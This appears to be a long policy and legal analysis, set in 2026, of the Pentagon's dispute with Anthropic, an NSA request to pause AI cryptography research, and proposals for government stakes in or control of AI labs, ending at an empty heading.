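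Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design to "deny" its function. Katsas held that this definition requires no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

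Anthropic had answered that it has no back door or kill switch, that a deployed Claude model can't change on its own, and that the company can't see what the military asks it. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's influence comes through training but pointed out that every new version brings new training. Bot Mutiny quotes his opinion as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also thought that Hegseth could reasonably make a clean break instead of examining each contractor's every use of Claude.

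Katsas rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. He also rejected the complaint about lack of notice, reasoning that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing because the Pentagon had sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had turned down the appeal on 3 June.

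Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts and cannot cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

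The two rulings on the statutes don't conflict. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and Congress left out the word "adversary" in 2018. But Katsas's reading has no obvious limit, because every lab trains its models to refuse some requests. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had treated that unpredictability as a reason to let Hegseth act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is sufficient grounds, a secretary could exclude any AI company.

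The findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin had more evidence, including Trump's and Hegseth's posts, but the same secretary made both designations at the same time and relied on Michael's reasoning for both. The best evidence for Katsas is the ultimatum, which tied the threat to the clause two days before Amodei's public refusal. The best evidence against him is that the government later told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If that was the danger, signing the clause would not have removed it.

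The finding on notice also looks weak. In August the D.C. Circuit itself had faulted the Pentagon for listing Hesai as a "Chinese military company" without first letting it respond. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's case was more urgent, even though Hegseth was content to keep using Claude for up to six months.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without proof of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions point to narrower threats.

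Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit probably will rehear this one, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when Morse's article came out on 20 November. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a court rules otherwise. The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal while they waited for the D.C. Circuit.

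### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) argues that no company should dictate the terms of war, least of all a rich one with an ideological agenda. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, against 15 for Anthropic. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology puts operations at risk even if it never intends sabotage.

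In the most worrying example, Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's permission. But Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, testified that the company never wanted a role in approving operations and had offered contract wording that disclaimed any veto. Anthropic has also said publicly that operational decisions belong to the military.

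Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline work it thinks unsafe, and that the customer can then buy elsewhere. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also knows better than its customers where its models fail, so the military loses useful warnings if suppliers are afraid to give them.

The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and end the contract, but not for a company that sells software to a missile manufacturer's accounts department to lose that customer as well. Anthropic's position also has a weak point, because while Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, its limits restricted what the military could do in practice, whatever the company intended. With several suppliers, one company's refusal would restrict the military much less.

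### What the other labs accepted

The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. In 2025 it had given OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April.

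OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The encyclopaedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute* describes the deal as rushed and lacking the constraints Anthropic had sought. OpenAI disagreed, saying it had kept its own limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the wording it published barred its models from directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

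The value of a limit like OpenAI's depends on what Pentagon policy requires. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

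The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target, and then let the weapon find the targets. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before forces use them, but the deputy secretary can waive that review in urgent cases. Some systems are exempt, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

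The directive also requires realistic testing and compliance with the laws of war, but the Pentagon wrote it and can rewrite it without asking Congress. If a new secretary relaxed the directive, the limit in OpenAI's published wording would loosen with it, whereas Anthropic's terms would have required the secretary to renegotiate before using Claude in such a weapon.

The military was using AI in combat while the lawsuits went on. According to Fox News, it confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. Human control over those decisions is a practice that the military could change under an "any lawful use" standard.

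### Agencies kept using Anthropic's models

The day after Trump's order, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. Within about a week of the order, the Treasury, the State Department, the General Services Administration and others had blocked Claude or begun to remove it.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the status quo before the bans. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war (order quoted by MeriTalk). From then on Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but could not take new Pentagon contracts. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that the administration was letting government employees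 and contractors keep using Claude.

Dear Hueman, citing Reuters, reports that some Pentagon officials were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they expected a settlement, and that some developers there didn't want to give up agents they had built with it. It is unclear how much of the removal the Pentagon had finished by September. As late as the summer, government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated, but they were arguing that the company had suffered no harm.

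Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's Mythos model made the ban look even stranger. In March, the Pentagon had found the company's products too risky for its systems. Yet by April, according to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, were deploying Mythos. CISA also had access by June. Officials may have believed that Mythos was valuable enough to justify the risk, but they gave Lin no evidence to explain the contradiction.

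### What purchasing power can do

Anthropic kept both limits despite the Pentagon's request, and it has since listed on the stock market. Exclusion can deprive a company of customers, but it can't force the company to supply its product on the government's terms. In this case, the Pentagon also lost a model that its own staff wanted to keep.

The measures hurt Anthropic, though the extent of the damage is disputed. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers had asked how working with Anthropic would affect them. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company by then.

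Much of the pressure on Anthropic comes from other firms' caution. In the California case, the government accepted that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The 2018 law is similarly limited to contracts with the agency and subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for it. After the September ruling, however, a legal analysis in Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Dropping them is simpler than proving that no employee used Claude on a military project. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors unsure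 what else might count as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic was able to refuse because most of its customers are outside the military. A start-up that depends on Pentagon contracts could not, and would probably sign the clause without arguing publicly. The threat may therefore have mainly affected companies that never appeared in court.

Other officials could also use this power, because the 2018 law lets the head of any covered agency exclude a supplier. The "any lawful use" rule is only a memorandum, so a later secretary could replace it with a demand for stricter safeguards than a lab wants to provide. If the September ruling survives, that lab would have trouble arguing that its good intentions protect it.

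## The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In autumn 2026, according to several news reports, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. The companies reportedly did so, although the agency had no obvious legal power to require it and is part of the Pentagon, which was still excluding Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

### What encryption protects

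Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) gives the example of the small padlock in a web browser, which shows that anyone who intercepts the connection will get gibberish. A related technique, the digital signature, lets a phone check that a software update came from the manufacturer.

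Much of this depends on public-key methods, which let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret while others listen in. These methods rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but seem impractical to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, and the main evidence is that good mathematicians have looked for decades without finding one. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) calls the assumptions that such problems are hard shaky and warns that AI might overturn them.

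Companies can often patch a software bug within days, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every product that uses it, and replacing the method takes years. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how, so a later repair doesn't protect messages they have already copied.

The NSA protects American secrets, which gives it a reason to get a cryptographic weakness repaired, but it also reads other countries' secrets, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about the weakness.

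Post-quantum cryptography already offers replacements for the older public-key methods. It uses mathematical problems that researchers expect to be too hard for even a powerful quantum computer to solve. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for switching that run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*.

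### What is known about the request

The government and the companies have confirmed the discoveries but not the pause. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA sounded more alarmed in a separate notice that day, describing "a significant threat" to the codes that keep sensitive information safe, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but not yet close. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, and that cryptocurrencies plunged.

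Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings, are keeping their methods secret, and are adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They didn't mention a pause or a request from the NSA.

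They also did not name the affected methods. Two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, online banking and email (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

The pause is known only from unnamed sources. According to a New York Times story of 3 December, summarised by Faisal, the NSA had asked both companies to halt the work and confine any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, traced the episode to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and NIST's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not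 broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did.

Reuters' sources were more definite in a story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. They also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking findings, and make companies limit what their customers could do in this field.

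Faisal, citing The Information, writes that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The NSA may have prompted the instruction, or OpenAI may have come to the same conclusion by itself.

The NSA has pushed back on these reports, saying that it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026). That statement could be true even if the NSA asked a few companies to stop one line of research.

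The NSA probably did make a request of this kind. The news outlets may have shared sources, but Sam Altman came close to confirming it on a podcast that aired on 6 December. He called encryption a special case and said that "who sees what when" was a decision for the government. The joint statement also cites a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, and there would be little reason to make that point if nobody had asked the companies to slow down.

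### Which laws could reach a lab's findings

No published account identifies a law behind the request. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposed rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That statement concerned the voluntary testing programme, which gives the agency no power to stop research.

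Under the long-standing executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The NSA could therefore classify its own analysis of a weakness that Anthropic reported, but Anthropic would still own its original notes.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work through the patent system. The patent office shows defence agencies any application that might matter to national security. If an agency decides that disclosure would be harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years.

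But a lab that finds a mathematical weakness has little reason to apply for a patent, and probably couldn't get one, because American law doesn't allow patents on abstract mathematics. Without an application, officials can't issue an order. Even a valid order would bar the lab only from disclosing the invention, not from continuing its research. The act is more likely to affect someone who invents a better code and might want to patent it.

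The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. It is the source of what lawyers call the "born secret" rule, under which nuclear weapons information is secret without a secrecy order. The rule covers "restricted data", which the act defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it.

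No comparable statute covers cryptography, so Congress would have to pass one, and courts might not uphold it. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act's "born secret" rule is compatible with free speech. The rule would also be harder to apply to cryptography, because a theorem about numbers may have ordinary uses and its significance for encryption may become clear only years later.

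Export controls are the government's most usable existing power. The Commerce Department used them to force Fable 5 offline in June, and it could probably also use them to stop a lab from sharing unpublished technical findings with foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. That would disrupt the research, but a team of Americans could continue it.

The reported plan for a small team could give the government the control it now lacks. If the team worked for the NSA under a contract, the government could classify the results, and leaking them would carry criminal penalties. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work this way. The team would be a smaller version of the secret national project that some people propose for frontier AI as a whole.

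The companies had practical reasons to agree without a legal order. Anthropic had already seen its newest model taken offline for 19 days and lost its Pentagon business after disagreements with officials. On 5 December Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", according to Caputo and colleagues. Clayton was using an unenforceable accord to remind the companies of their obligations to the government.

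### The earlier dispute over academic cryptography

The NSA has tried to restrain private cryptographers before. Until the mid-1970s it had little competition in the United States. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT published the first practical public-key methods, and the agency worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at a forthcoming conference might violate arms export rules. Meyer claimed to be writing as a private citizen. Stanford's Martin Hellman still spoke at the conference, but he presented the work of two graduate students himself because the university could more easily defend a professor in court. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin,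 had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. That year Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the arms export rules to stop scientists from sharing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part while others ignored the scheme, which gradually faded as open research grew.

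A 1989 case is closer to the present one because the NSA's request went to a company. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed to withhold a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone asked to review the paper gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

The conflict continued into the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). By 2000, officials had relaxed most export limits on encryption software. The public-key methods that had worried the NSA became the basis of online shopping and banking.

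In the 1970s the NSA was trying to slow the spread of strong codes. Now it is worried about people finding holes in codes that everyone uses, which is a better reason for caution. Keeping research unpublished should be easier this time, at least inside the United States, because the agency is dealing with three companies that already keep much of their research private, instead of academics whose careers depend on publishing.

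### Should research wait for repairs?

The first argument for delay is that repairs take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will take longer. Until then, a detailed account of a weakness is valuable to thieves. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work, and the labs are responsible for their own security. Pausing the research reduces this risk by leaving less to steal, while withholding publication still leaves unpublished work that thieves can take.

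Secrecy has worked before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a general way to attack ciphers, built their new cipher to resist it, and kept the technique secret after talking to the NSA. Academics published it only around 1990, so users were protected for some 15 years from a danger they didn't know about. But IBM could fix its cipher before anybody used it, while the weaknesses found in 2026 are in cryptography that is already in use.

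Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won computing's Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research but accepts that defenders may need time to respond before a dangerous finding becomes public. She also welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and would benefit from more spending on them, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

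The timing supports Goldwasser. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. On that estimate, a Chinese lab could have models as capable as today's American ones by early March 2027, before the two companies expect to finish their own repairs. The lab would still have to look in the right place, but every lab in the world could learn from the December announcements that there are weaknesses to find. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within months, which also suggests that others can.

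A general pause would also interrupt testing of the new standards, which still need it and which the government is urging everyone to adopt. On 30 November, Anthropic published AI-assisted research on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. The research is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses, and Goldwasser says the proposed attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. Still, it would be better to learn of a practical flaw now than after the world has switched. The NSA could ask labs to stop developing attacks on the old methods while encouraging them to test the new ones.

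The proposed first look is harder to defend if only the NSA gets it. Castro recalls that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the agency's secret efforts to undermine cryptography, including its influence over a key-generation standard that NIST later withdrew. An agency with that history shouldn't be the only one deciding when the public hears about a weakness. Labs could report to the NSA and CISA at the same time, with a fixed deadline for warning the organisations at risk.

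## Proposals for a national AI project or public ownership of AI companies

The small cryptography team that the NSA reportedly wants would put one line of research under government control and leave the rest of each lab alone. Under much broader proposals, the government could take shares in the frontier labs, merge them into one national project, or nationalise them, which means owning and running them itself. President Trump told TIME magazine in late September 2026 that he wouldn't nationalise the labs but "might" take stakes in them, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

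The table runs from the lightest form of involvement to the heaviest.

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who controls the staff | Who decides on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security help and clearances | The company | The company, with government vetting for secret work | The company |
| Contract partnership | The company, sometimes with a copy on government networks | The company | The company, except for the government's own use under the contract |
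| Equity stake | The company | The company | The company's board, on which the government may or may not have a say |
| Direction under the Defense Production Act | The company | The company | The company, but the government can go first and perhaps set terms |
| Merged project | A joint venture under government security rules | The joint venture, with strict government vetting | Senior officials, probably up to the president |
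| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | The government |

Labs and agencies already use lighter forms of government involvement. Anthropic, for example, had a top secret clearance and a Pentagon contract before their relationship broke down. The government can also control deployment without owning a company, as it did when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June.

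### Plans for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting what will happen, whether or not people like it. He thinks officials won't leave AI to "a random SF startup" once they see it as a decisive weapon.

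Aschenbrenner expects the labs, the cloud companies and the government to form something like a joint venture, rather than the army taking over the labs' offices. The Pentagon would deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site while Congress paid for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Companies could sell civilian products later, as Boeing did when it turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

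In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The details were closer to a huge purchasing programme than to a secret laboratory. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating for their supplies. It didn't propose that the labs merge or say who should hold the models' weights.

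*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) focuses more on espionage. It claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, but also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, considered a full takeover unlikely. It expected the US government to gain control gradually, using whichever legal power or contract suited each concern as it arose. The government's actions in 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Officials created a classified benchmark, took one model offline, delayed another and reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research. But nobody in government has described these steps as one plan, and some of them conflict. For example, the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems while other agencies were trying to get Mythos.

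Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn "somber" around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacked something critical. Mythos came close to that when it found vulnerabilities in classified systems. But so far officials have responded with tests and restrictions, and the labs are still competing.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* explains why the government might continue to leave AI development to private companies. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet the government never took over its development and remains one customer among many. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, so the case for a national project depends heavily on whether AI turns out to be more like electricity or nuclear weapons. AI doesn't closely resemble either at present, because it is a mass consumer product that also finds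 vulnerabilities in military networks.

### What a Manhattan Project would cost today

The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission for scientific research. In his order, Trump compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These are contract partnerships that leave the labs in charge of their own model weights, staff and releases.

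The funding is also very different. According to Aschenbrenner, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, puts that share at about $100 billion in today's economy, but with GDP at roughly $32 trillion in 2026, it would be about $128 billion.

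| | Dollars per year | Share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan or Apollo at its peak, scaled to 2026 | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture ($500 billion over four years) | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 | About $650 billion | 2% |
| First Genesis Mission awards, December 2025 | About $0.32 billion | 0.001% |

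A project on the scale of Apollo would spend about $128 billion a year, roughly a fifth of what four companies were planning at the start of 2026 to invest. A common industry estimate is that each gigawatt of AI data centre costs around $50 billion, so this budget would pay for about 2.5 gigawatts a year, while Stargate alone is meant to reach 10 gigawatts.

The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because the companies use much of their capacity to serve customers, while a national project could put nearly all of its capacity into research. Congress could also spend more than 0.4% of GDP, but to match the four companies it would have to spend the equivalent of about two thirds of the current defence budget every year. When the government built the atomic bomb in the 1940s, it had no private American rival to outbid. A national AI project would probably have to rely on the companies'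 own money and data centres, and their investors would want something in return.

### Shares in AI companies

Trump's model for public ownership is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 he announced that Intel had agreed to give the government a 10% stake, and said he would do more such deals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*). The government got 9.9% for $8.9 billion, and by May 2026 the shares were worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Trump said he regretted not asking for more.

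The Intel stake brings the government money but almost no control. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It paid for the stake with federal awards that Intel was already due to receive. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable unpaid grants that officials could convert into shares. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public equity in such companies. Congress would have to create one, or the companies would have to donate the shares.

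Sam Altman suggested donations to the administration in early 2025, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) then set out a public version of the idea, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. By July 2026, Altman was reportedly proposing that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

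Trump said in June that public ownership would make Americans rich (Axios, *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, 2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per U.S. resident. Making Americans rich would require stakes in many companies or a much higher valuation.

A bigger concern is that the shares would affect the government's own judgement. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and pointed out that the government would then gain from helping the company grow. If officials wanted to delay a dangerous model and the company's value fell by 10% in response, the Treasury would lose $6 billion on paper. That is small next to the federal budget, but a president who often quotes the value of the government's Intel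 shares would notice the loss.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make large AI companies issue new stock until the public owned half of each. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, so an investor who had owned 10% would be left with 5%. Sanders wants the public's shares to carry real power, so the rule would apply to every class of stock, and founders couldn't keep control through special voting shares. The bill covers businesses with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including developers that have used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train a model.

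A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and name as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission's directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit from other shareholders. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needed a majority but couldn't pass one alone.

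The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. This is a sensible rule against price-fixing, but it would probably also stop the commission from making the labs slow down together. That leaves a safety gap, because the labs' leaders say they can't slow down on their own.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's expected size at $7 trillion. The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. However, it bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. The cash would therefore have to come mainly from dividends, which fast-growing companies that reinvest their income rarely pay.

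CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill may do better in the new Congress, but Trump could still veto it, and he has shown interest only in much smaller ownership stakes.

### What the Defense Production Act could make a lab do

The government could use the Defense Production Act to direct a lab without owning any of it. When Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined what the law would allow. The relevant part is Title I, which goes well beyond the reporting rules President Biden based on another part of the act.

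Title I lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software, so the government could almost certainly demand that its requests to Claude be processed before everyone else's. The president can also make a company accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. An order reserving part of a lab's computing power for military work would rely on this allocation power, which officials have barely used since the Korean War.

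The law is less clear when the government demands more. If the Pentagon asked for Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, it would argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, while Anthropic would argue that Claude without those limits is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Federal rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, though the Commerce Department can override that. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government in this dispute.

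An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Courts are wary of agencies that claim enormous powers from vague wording, and Anthropic could argue that the order forced it to express values it rejects. An order to hand over the weights permanently would probably be even harder to defend, because the labs sell only access to their closed models.

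A company that refuses a valid order risks criminal penalties. Anthropic would therefore probably have complied under protest and asked a court to suspend the order within days. The administration never issued the order, because it apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply chain risk designation, as Lawfare reported.

Congress may narrow the Defense Production Act. The president must currently find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That test fits chips better than model weights, which a lab can copy at almost no cost. A House bill, which the responsible committee approved 41 to 0, would also require a declared emergency or disaster. A president can declare a national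 emergency himself, so this would be a fairly low barrier.

Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress presumably extended it, because CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that in late October the administration was still planning to use it to raise fuel production.

A less discussed but possibly more useful part of the act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a legal defence against antitrust lawsuits. This power doesn't expire with the rest of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. If the labs wanted to pool their security work or agree on a joint delay, it could give them some legal protection without a merger.

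### Taking over a lab completely

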